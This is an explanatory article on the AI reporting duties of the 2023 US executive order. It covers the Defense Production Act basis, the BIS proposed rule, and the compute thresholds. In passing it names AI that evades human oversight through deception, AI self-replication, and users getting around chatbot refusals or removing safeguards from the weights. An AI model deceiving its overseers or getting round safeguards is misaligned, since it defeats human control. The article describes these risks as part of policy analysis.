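# Reporting duties for dual-use foundation models under the 2023 US executive order on AI

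## The 2023 order and what it asked AI developers to report

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions in it for over 50 federal entities, on matters ranging from visas for AI specialists to the labeling of synthetic content. Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to obtain information, on a continuing basis, from private companies developing the most powerful AI models about what they were training, who held the resulting models, how securely the models were held, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January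 2025.

These duties covered only reporting. Developers did not need government permission to begin training a model or to release one, and section 4.2(a) did not require them to run safety tests. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, required companies to report the results of relevant testing. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, that meant the results of any testing "that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers. A company that had run no tests had no results to report, and the section did not penalize it for that. Some early accounts nonetheless described testing as mandatory. The law firm Covington wrote that the order required red-teaming, and Roll Call's *Biden compels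 AI companies to share safety data* described tests that companies must undertake before release.

Before the order, in September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a new federal agency with authority to license companies that develop generative AI, according to Roll Call. Section 4.2(a) created no such agency or licensing power. A senior official quoted by CIO Dive said the White House had not considered restrictions such as taking already public systems off the market. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the order would need mandated action to be effective.

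### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that they have the force of law when they rest on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. An order with neither basis has no legal force. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them producing through a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because no statute or constitutional provision authorized it.

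A president needs statutory authority to require information from private AI companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute for directing industry toward the national defense. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to require reports and records from any person. Richards notes that Trump had used the same Act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry processors operating during the COVID-19 pandemic.

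Executive orders are also easy to undo, since any later president can revoke one and Congress can nullify one that rests on power it delegated. Like many such documents, the 2023 order had closing provisions under which it created no right that any party could enforce in court against the government. A member of the public therefore could not have used it to make the Commerce Department collect reports.

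Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, and companies had no duty to report until the department acted. The department assigned the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already held the president's power to gather information under the Defense Production Act (DPA) through an older executive order and a further delegation within the department. BIS described these delegations in its proposal for quarterly reports, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register that September.

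An archived profile, *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, describes the bureau as a licensing, regulatory and enforcement agency that controls exports of commercial technology and less sensitive military items. BIS also surveys the defense industrial base, the industries that military supply depends on. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran it, presented the AI reports as a continuation of those surveys. The reporting duties did not involve the bureau's export licensing powers.

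### Training runs, model weights and red-teaming

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, computers feed the model data, compare its output with what the data contain, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, often over weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The order uses the phrase "training run" only in section 4.2(c), a separate provision on foreign customers who rent American cloud computers. Section 4.2(a) refers more broadly to activities related to "training, developing, or producing" models.

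The order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs. Once training ends, the weights are for most practical purposes the model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so a thief who copies the files gets the product of the training run without paying for it.

Red-teaming is organized testing in which testers act as adversaries to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The order's definition is broad and includes discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior as well as the potential for misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described red-teaming more narrowly, as testing for dangerous capabilities such as the ability to assist in cyberattacks or to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

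### The information that section 4.2(a) covered

The reporting duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose them. The word "intent" covers companies that have not yet trained anything, and "potential" covers models whose abilities are not yet known. Some such wording is unavoidable if the government wants to hear about training while it is under way, because dangerous abilities show up in tests, which can't be run until there is a model to test.

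Such a company had to tell the government about any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce these models. It also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats". This was presumably out of concern about tampering, since an intruder who can alter the data or code during training can alter the resulting model.

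The company had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's machines. A table by Harris and Jaikaran mistakenly lists this item as "data ownership", but the order did not ask who owned the training data.

The company also owed its red-team results, together with a description of what it had done to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved those results. Until NIST's guidance appeared, the relevant tests were those on four subjects:

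- lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation

When BIS restated the duties in section 4.2(a)(i) in the Federal Register in 2024, it added a category that is not in the order: other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The addition matters because a company can work out fairly well what it must report about training, weights and test results, but "other information" about risk has no obvious limit.

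Section 4.2(a)(ii) placed a separate reporting duty on a wider group, covering companies, individuals and any other organization or entity that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the acquisition, development or possession, along with the cluster's location and total computing power, but nothing about model weights or tests. A cloud company that only rented out machines would have had to report only on its hardware, while a developer with its own data center would also have had to report all the required information about its models.

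### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" is an export-control term for things with both civilian and military applications. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build many different products. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" by several conditions, most of which describe the large systems behind modern chatbots.

The model must be trained on broad data, which excludes a system trained only to read X-rays, for example. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting withheld parts of the data, such as the next word of a text, without people labeling each example. Because of the word "generally", an unusual training method would not by itself exclude a model. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, with no exact minimum given, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

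Many harmless models could meet those conditions, so a dual-use foundation model must also show "high levels of performance", or be one that "could be easily modified" to show them, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety. The wording on modification covers a model that does poorly at a dangerous task as released but would do well after a little further training. The order does not specify how easy the modification must be or how high the performance. Covington saw some ambiguity in how the government would decide which models qualified, and thought companies would need official guidance.

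The order gives three examples of such dangers, introduced by "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. The first is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model need not invent a new weapon to qualify, because the comparison is with what a non-expert could do without it. The second is a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of potential targets. A program that finds bugs in a single product would probably not qualify.

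The remaining example is a model that permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, take this to mean that the AI itself evades oversight, which is the natural reading. On that reading, the danger differs in kind from weapons and hacking because it may not require a person with bad intentions.

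The definition's examples differ from the interim list of red-team subjects. The list includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and it includes self-replication instead of deception. A model could therefore meet the definition because of a danger for which the company did not yet have to report test results.

A model meets the definition even if its developer provides technical safeguards against misuse. The order gives no reason for this, but such safeguards usually restrict access to an ability without removing it from the weights. Commercial chatbots, for example, refuse many dangerous requests because their developers have trained them to, or because filters screen their inputs and outputs. Users find wordings that get around refusals, and someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters or train the refusals away. Dougall and Ostrowski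 list the removal of safeguards among the risks of publicly available weights.

Good safeguards did not exempt a developer from reporting, though it could describe them among its measures to meet safety objectives. If safeguards had exempted a model, nearly every commercial developer could have claimed the exemption, and the government would have learned nothing about the protection of weights in the cases where theft would do the most harm.

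A company could not tell from this in advance whether it had to report. The order directed Commerce to write technical conditions that would settle the question. Until then, it used a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which for most models was more than 10²⁶ operations. A senior official quoted by CIO Dive believed that no system then on the market reached the threshold and called the measure "primarily forward-looking".

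### The developers' own frameworks, and the sequence of events

During the same period, the leading developers published their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December 2023, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily and could rewrite them. The frameworks cover much of the same subject matter as section 4.2(a), but they commit a company to act on its test results, whereas the order only required it to report them.

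BIS collected information through a mandatory survey in January 2024, and its proposal in the Federal Register that September would have made the collection quarterly. The table lists these steps alongside the companies' publications and the deadlines that Harris and Jaikaran worked out from the order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, as Roll Call reported |
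| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends its survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models |
| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for Commerce to require reports |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
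| 26 July 2024 | Deadline for NIST's guidance on red-teaming |
| 9 September 2024 | BIS releases the proposed rule, which appears in the Federal Register two days later |
| 11 October 2024 | Public comment on the proposed rule closes |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order, before BIS has issued a final rule |

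## The Defense Production Act as legal authority for the reports

The order invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) without naming a specific provision. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, inferred from the order's wording and the Commerce Department's later statements that the department was relying mainly on section 705. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this when it published the proposed rule in September 2024.

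### Section 705 and the delegation to BIS

Section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand reports, make people keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, by regulation, subpoena or other means. The information has to be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the DPA, but the president has discretion to decide whether it is. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to studies of US industry's ability to support the national defense.

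The section also limits this power by requiring the president to issue regulations. These must ensure that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data on the subject.

BIS held this power by delegation under Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed in March 2012. President Donald Trump amended that order in September 2026, but the change concerned powers over energy, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

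BIS has mostly used section 705 to survey the defense industrial base and produce written assessments. LawAI cites one on supply chains for information and communications technology, which BIS finished in February 2022, and notes that BIS had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement of a similar survey, in which BIS and the Pentagon would ask about 500 manufacturing entities what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

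Willfully failing to comply with section 705 is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a company that can afford a training run near the order's threshold, so the risk of prison for an executive would probably have mattered more. The government can also go to court without prosecuting anyone. A federal district court can order a person who defies a subpoena to comply and punish further refusal as contempt, and section 706 lets the president seek an injunction against anyone who violates the Act.

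Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that companies submit if the president deems it confidential or the company has asked for confidential treatment. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report. BIS promised in the Federal Register to treat everything submitted under the proposed rule as confidential.

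The president can release protected information after determining that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. It is less clear how far the clause limits sharing within the government. Until 1992, the section also had a paragraph on information gathered by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. That paragraph expressly barred disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The surviving clause does not mention other agencies, so a developer could not have been sure that its report would stay inside BIS.

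### What the Act counts as national defense

Since section 705 serves the administration of the DPA, its reach depends heavily on what the Act means by "national defense". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, sets out the statutory definition. It covers:

- programs for military and energy production or construction
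- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations
- homeland security, stockpiling and space
- "any directly related activity"
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief statute
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure

In 1950, this definition covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

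The Act defines "critical infrastructure" broadly, as physical or cyber-based systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which includes economic security and public health or safety. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model describes the relevant risks in much the same terms. However, BIS quoted only the first part of the "national defense" definition in the proposed rule and left out the protection of critical infrastructure, which was arguably the easiest way to connect AI-assisted hacking with the Act's purposes.

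### BIS's argument from defense needs

BIS argued in the Federal Register that AI models were becoming integral to industries that the national defense depends on. Manufacturers use them to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more maneuverable and accurate. Makers of satellites and radar use them to help their devices capture signals and remove noise better, and cybersecurity companies use them to detect and respond to attacks faster.

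The evidence BIS gave for this was mostly company publicity, including an announcement by the defense company Shield AI about AI-piloted flights of an unmanned jet. These examples concern AI in general, and a system that flies a drone need not be a dual-use foundation model. BIS predicted that foundation models could help military products work in more environments, respond better to unexpected signals and counter more kinds of cyberattack. It also argued that because other countries were working to integrate such models into their defenses, American suppliers would need to do the same to stay competitive.

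BIS reasoned that if the military's suppliers were going to need these models, the government had to make sure they could get them. To decide whether to stimulate development, the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, and what the models under development were like. This part of the argument is closest to the Act's traditional purpose, since Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.

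Suppliers would also need models that worked reliably, because an unpredictable model in a military product could injure or kill people. BIS wanted to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them. It also asked about cybersecurity, because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate a model, and the government could not rely on one without knowing how well the developer protected it.

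BIS also argued that the country had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors who might use the models, for example to develop weapons. This was its main reason for wanting red-team results, which would help the government decide whether to invest in countering a dangerous capability or ensure better safeguards against theft and misuse. Here the developer is a possible source of danger as well as a possible supplier, and the connection with production is looser. But the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, and officials can prepare better for an attack if they know what a model would let an attacker do.

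BIS's argument supports some of the reports better than others. A developer would have had to report even if it had no defense customers and wanted none. That requirement makes sense for surveying a whole industry or learning what an adversary could steal, but much less sense for choosing reliable products for the military. BIS's reasoning does not separately address loss of human control, one of the three dangers in the order's definition, and that danger fits only loosely under reliability.

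### The dispute over legality

According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Republican elected officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's use of the DPA. Some said that the Act was about production, not restriction, and others that AI did not present a national emergency. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, developed the emergency argument in its comment on the proposed rule. According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), the foundation argued that the DPA is an emergency statute, which presidents should not use in ordinary times for purposes not directly related to defense production. Bullock, who also writes for LawAI, thought the concerns about executive power were legitimate but the legal case was unsound.

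The duties covered only reporting, so the objection about restriction misdescribes them. The emergency argument has little support in the statute. Section 705 contains no emergency condition, and Mehra, who also thought Biden's use of the Act unlawful, quotes a passage on meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". A bill now before Congress would limit the Title I power over contracts to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress would not need to add this limit if it already applied to the whole Act.

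Mehra accepts that section 705 gives the president broad discretion, but argues that it covers only information that helps administer the Act, which exists to secure critical goods and services for the national defense. Mehra writes that presidents have generally used the Act to meet tangible needs in a crisis. Gerald Ford used it to streamline construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Jimmy Carter to fund synthetic fuels during the energy crisis, and Trump and Biden to speed up the supply of COVID-19 vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and the order required reports of what Mehra calls "abstract knowledge". Mehra concludes that the reports would mainly serve future regulation.

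Mehra is right that the information must serve the purposes of the DPA, which is presumably why BIS explained the defense need at such length. But the history mostly concerns other parts of the Act. Section 705 lets the government collect information, and the sentence Congress added in 2003 allows studies of industrial capability without requiring a shortage. Mehra also criticizes section 4.2 for several aims, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, that appear in the order's general statements of purpose and policy. The reporting duties themselves dealt with training, security and dangerous capabilities.

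Mehra also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Mehra argued that compliance could be expensive, but gave no specific figures, and cited the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states during 2024 as evidence of the subject's political importance. Courts have usually applied the doctrine to agency regulations, so it would have suited a challenge to a final BIS rule better than a challenge to the order. But requiring a small number of developers to answer questions is a modest exercise of power, and Mehra acknowledged that courts tend to defer to the president on national security.

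In the same brief, Mehra conceded that some compulsory disclosure could be lawful. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order from Trump that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a concrete connection with defense capabilities, a focus on specific threats, and measures that met tangible defense needs. Mehra took the first requirement from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Bill Clinton on government procurement.

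After that concession, the disagreement is about how closely a question must relate to defense. BIS's questions about cybersecurity and help with biological weapons come fairly close to Mehra's standard, but its catch-all category of other information about safety, reliability and security risks does not.

The open-ended duty to report raises a harder legal problem. Earlier assessments surveyed an industry at one point in time, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which LawAI describes as unusual. Bullock replied that nothing in the Act prevents a continuous survey. The Act's text supports him, since a power to require reports and record-keeping by regulation suits a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire.

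BIS had to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance, and a company could have argued that it had not really defined the scope. As Bullock notes, under the proposed rule BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, and he expected both the questions and the uses of the answers to change as AI advanced. This argument seems better than the claim that the DPA applies only in emergencies, although BIS could have answered it by describing each round of questions in advance.

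Bullock defended a broad reading by pointing out that presidents of both parties had long used the Act for purposes not directly related to defense production. The government had used it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001, and to stop Chinese companies from acquiring interests in US semiconductor companies. These cases show how broadly the executive has understood "national defense", but they are weaker evidence about section 705 because neither was an information survey. Mehra thought that two other uses of the Act, Trump's order on meat-processing plants and Biden's on baby formula, had exceeded the statute.

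Bullock also argued that probably only a developer subject to the duties could have sued, and that none seemed inclined to. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes to the proposed rule, but neither they nor their competitors opposed mandatory reporting in principle. This made the duties likely to survive, but it has no bearing on whether they were lawful. The leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and they had little to gain from suing the government.

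When Trump revoked the order, no court had ruled on whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting duties. The Act's text favors Bullock's position on the main categories of information. He quotes a 2021 paper by the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who wrote that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker also predicted there that using section 705 on private AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy".

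### Objections of policy

Other objections would apply even if every court upheld the duties. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he remarked that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. The remark had no legal force, as LawAI observes, and Congress expressly approved industry studies in 2003. Still, it fairly states a concern about executive power, and Bush had used the Act himself.

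Mehra thought that disclosure requirements would slow American developers down and weaken the country in its competition with China. Bullock considered the burden slight, describing it as an e-mail or two to an agency every few months. Both probably exaggerate. A serious account of a developer's security and test results takes specialist staff time, and the proposed rule gave developers only 30 days to answer. But developers did not have to wait for approval, so the reports alone probably would not have delayed a model by much.

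Some critics make a broader complaint that administrations of both parties have stretched the Act too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) says the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Grabow is mainly concerned with subsidies, which the AI reports did not involve, but the reports depended on the same expanding idea of national defense. Bullock would also have preferred Congress to authorize the reporting system explicitly. In the meantime, he valued the proposed rule as a way for BIS to gain experience in deciding what to ask developers and understanding their answers.

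### The separate power to compel contracts

Section 705 belongs to Title VII, the Act's general provisions. Title I gives the president the much more forceful power to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. LawAI explains that BIS also administers this priority system. Contracts with either of the system's two ratings go ahead of all unrated orders, and those with the higher rating go ahead of those with the lower. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used these powers to get masks and ventilators made on its own timetable.

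In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The threat concerned what Anthropic would have to supply and on what terms. A demand under section 705 could have made the company describe its models, but not provide them. The episode lends some support to BIS's 2024 prediction, since the Pentagon is unlikely to have threatened to compel the supply of a model it did not need.

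Title I also allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory use this power to create a partial licensing system, for instance by allocating scarce AI chips only to developers that met its requirements. LawAI calls such a step unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and notes that no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Critics who feared that the DPA would be used to control AI development had more reason to worry about Title I than about the reports.

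### The proposed duty on cloud providers

The order's provisions on foreign users of US cloud services rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 statute lets the president regulate certain transactions involving a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under it that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to tell the department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal relied on an emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, so Commerce did not need to connect the rule with defense production. But because these powers apply only when a transaction involves a foreign interest, Commerce needed the DPA to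 require reports from an American developer training a model for itself in its own data center.

### Expiry and renewal of the Act

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, and it was not in force during the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order. The last long renewal ran until 30 September 2025, after which most of the Act's powers lapsed for about six weeks. Trump had revoked the AI order eight months before that lapse.

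Trump signed a funding law on 12 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). Section 130 of that law extended the DPA to 30 January 2026, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

Congress passed another short extension before that date. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the extension by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September. The administration has continued to use the Act. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports that on 8 October Trump announced plans to provide up to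 $150 million in Title III funding for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries. Most of the Act will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

The DPA Modernization Act would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August. The bill would narrow Title I and expand the definition of national defense, including by emphasizing public health events. A broader definition would tend to widen what the president can ask about under section 705.

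The effect of a lapse on section 705 is uncertain. The section grants the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but a note in the U.S. Code refers readers to the Act's general expiry clause for when the section itself terminates. Section 706 more clearly allows the government to prosecute offenses committed before an expiry. A president who wanted to require new reports from AI developers during a lapse could rely on the two-year wording, but a court might hold that the power had expired with the rest of the Act.

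## Which models and computing clusters had to be reported

Developers could not tell whether a model met the order's capability-based definition of a dual-use foundation model until they had trained and tested it. Section 4.2(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update technical conditions for the models and clusters that had to be reported, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined those conditions, the reporting duties applied above fixed amounts of computing power.

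These interim conditions covered "any model" above the threshold and none below it, regardless of how dangerous the model was. BIS took the same approach in the proposed rule, which would have required companies to notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold. The capability definition would have mattered only for the questions BIS sent in response.

### The interim figures and BIS's changes

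The order measured models by the total number of operations used in training, and clusters by how many operations the hardware could perform per second. People in the field often abbreviate both as FLOP, for floating-point operation, though the order also counted operations on whole numbers.

Most models had to be reported if their training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The machines only had to be "transitively" connected, so two of them counted as linked if a chain of fast connections ran between them through other machines.

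BIS kept the main figures in the proposed rule it published in the Federal Register in September 2024, but changed or clarified several of the conditions attached to them.

| Condition | The order, October 2023 | The proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
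| Speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
| Links between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No condition |
| One multiply-accumulate | No counting rule | Two operations |
| Fine-tuning | No counting rule | Counts as training |

The higher network speed threshold reduced the number of clusters that had to be reported. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast links, whereas a data center that runs many unrelated jobs can manage with slower ones. BIS did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s applied to each chip's link or to all of one machine's links combined. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so the two readings could differ by a factor of eight.

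Dropping the single-site condition widened the group of reportable clusters. A company with two linked data centers, each capable of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, had no cluster to report under the order, but would have had one under the proposed rule if the links were fast enough. This case was realistic, since Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. But BIS still referred to "data center networking", and it is unclear whether a cable between two cities would have counted.

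Some chips can skip the zeros in a calculation if half its numbers are zero in a regular pattern, a technique called sparsity. This halves the calculation time, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed. Developers seldom get that speed when training large models, so BIS's exclusion of sparsity made the figure more realistic. It also meant that some clusters did not have to be reported because they would have qualified only on the advertised speed.

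A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural network computation consists largely of these steps, and a chip can do both parts at once. BIS followed industry convention and counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would have halved its total and could have avoided reporting a run nearly twice the size of the threshold.

BIS also defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge general body of data, and fine-tuning, a later and usually smaller stage in which developers shape its behavior and skills. The wording leaves unclear whether the computation from the two stages should be added together. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning. The order's threshold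 applied to the whole model, whose total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed it. BIS's threshold applied to a training run, so a developer might have argued that these were two runs, both too small to report.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A common formula for the compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or four more.

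Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models. That is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of the same size.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the reporting threshold. This calculation counts only active parameters, meaning those used for each token, and many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each one. If the same model had a trillion parameters in total but only 50 billion active ones, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to "tens of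 billions of parameters" without distinguishing between active and total parameters.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their theoretical speed, the length of the run and the utilization, which is the share of that speed the chips reach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so over 95 days these chips could have done about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, which is still below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies a utilization of about a third.

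### How large a cluster at the threshold is

Running at full speed, a cluster at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Chips never sustain full speed because data takes time to arrive from memory and from other chips. At 40% utilization, the same run would take about 29 days.

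The number of chips a cluster needs to reach the threshold depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each value. Nvidia rates its H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which reduces the requirement to about 50,500 chips. Counting sparsity as well would reduce it to about 25,300.

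Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a precision. The "theoretical maximum" for training suggests the fastest format that developers can train with, which would favor the 8-bit count. But a company with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it trained only in 16 bits and had nothing to report. The choice matters more on newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16. The formula for a model's total operations, however, gives the same number at any precision.

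A developer could also cross the model threshold without a reportable cluster by training for longer. For example, 25,000 H100s fall below the cluster threshold in either format, but at 16 bits and 40% utilization they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days.

The cluster threshold was very high in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power at the end of that year, including the machines that served its users, equaled 103,000 H100s, or about one cluster at the threshold by the 16-bit count. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.7 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI now estimates that a single Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, about seven times the threshold.

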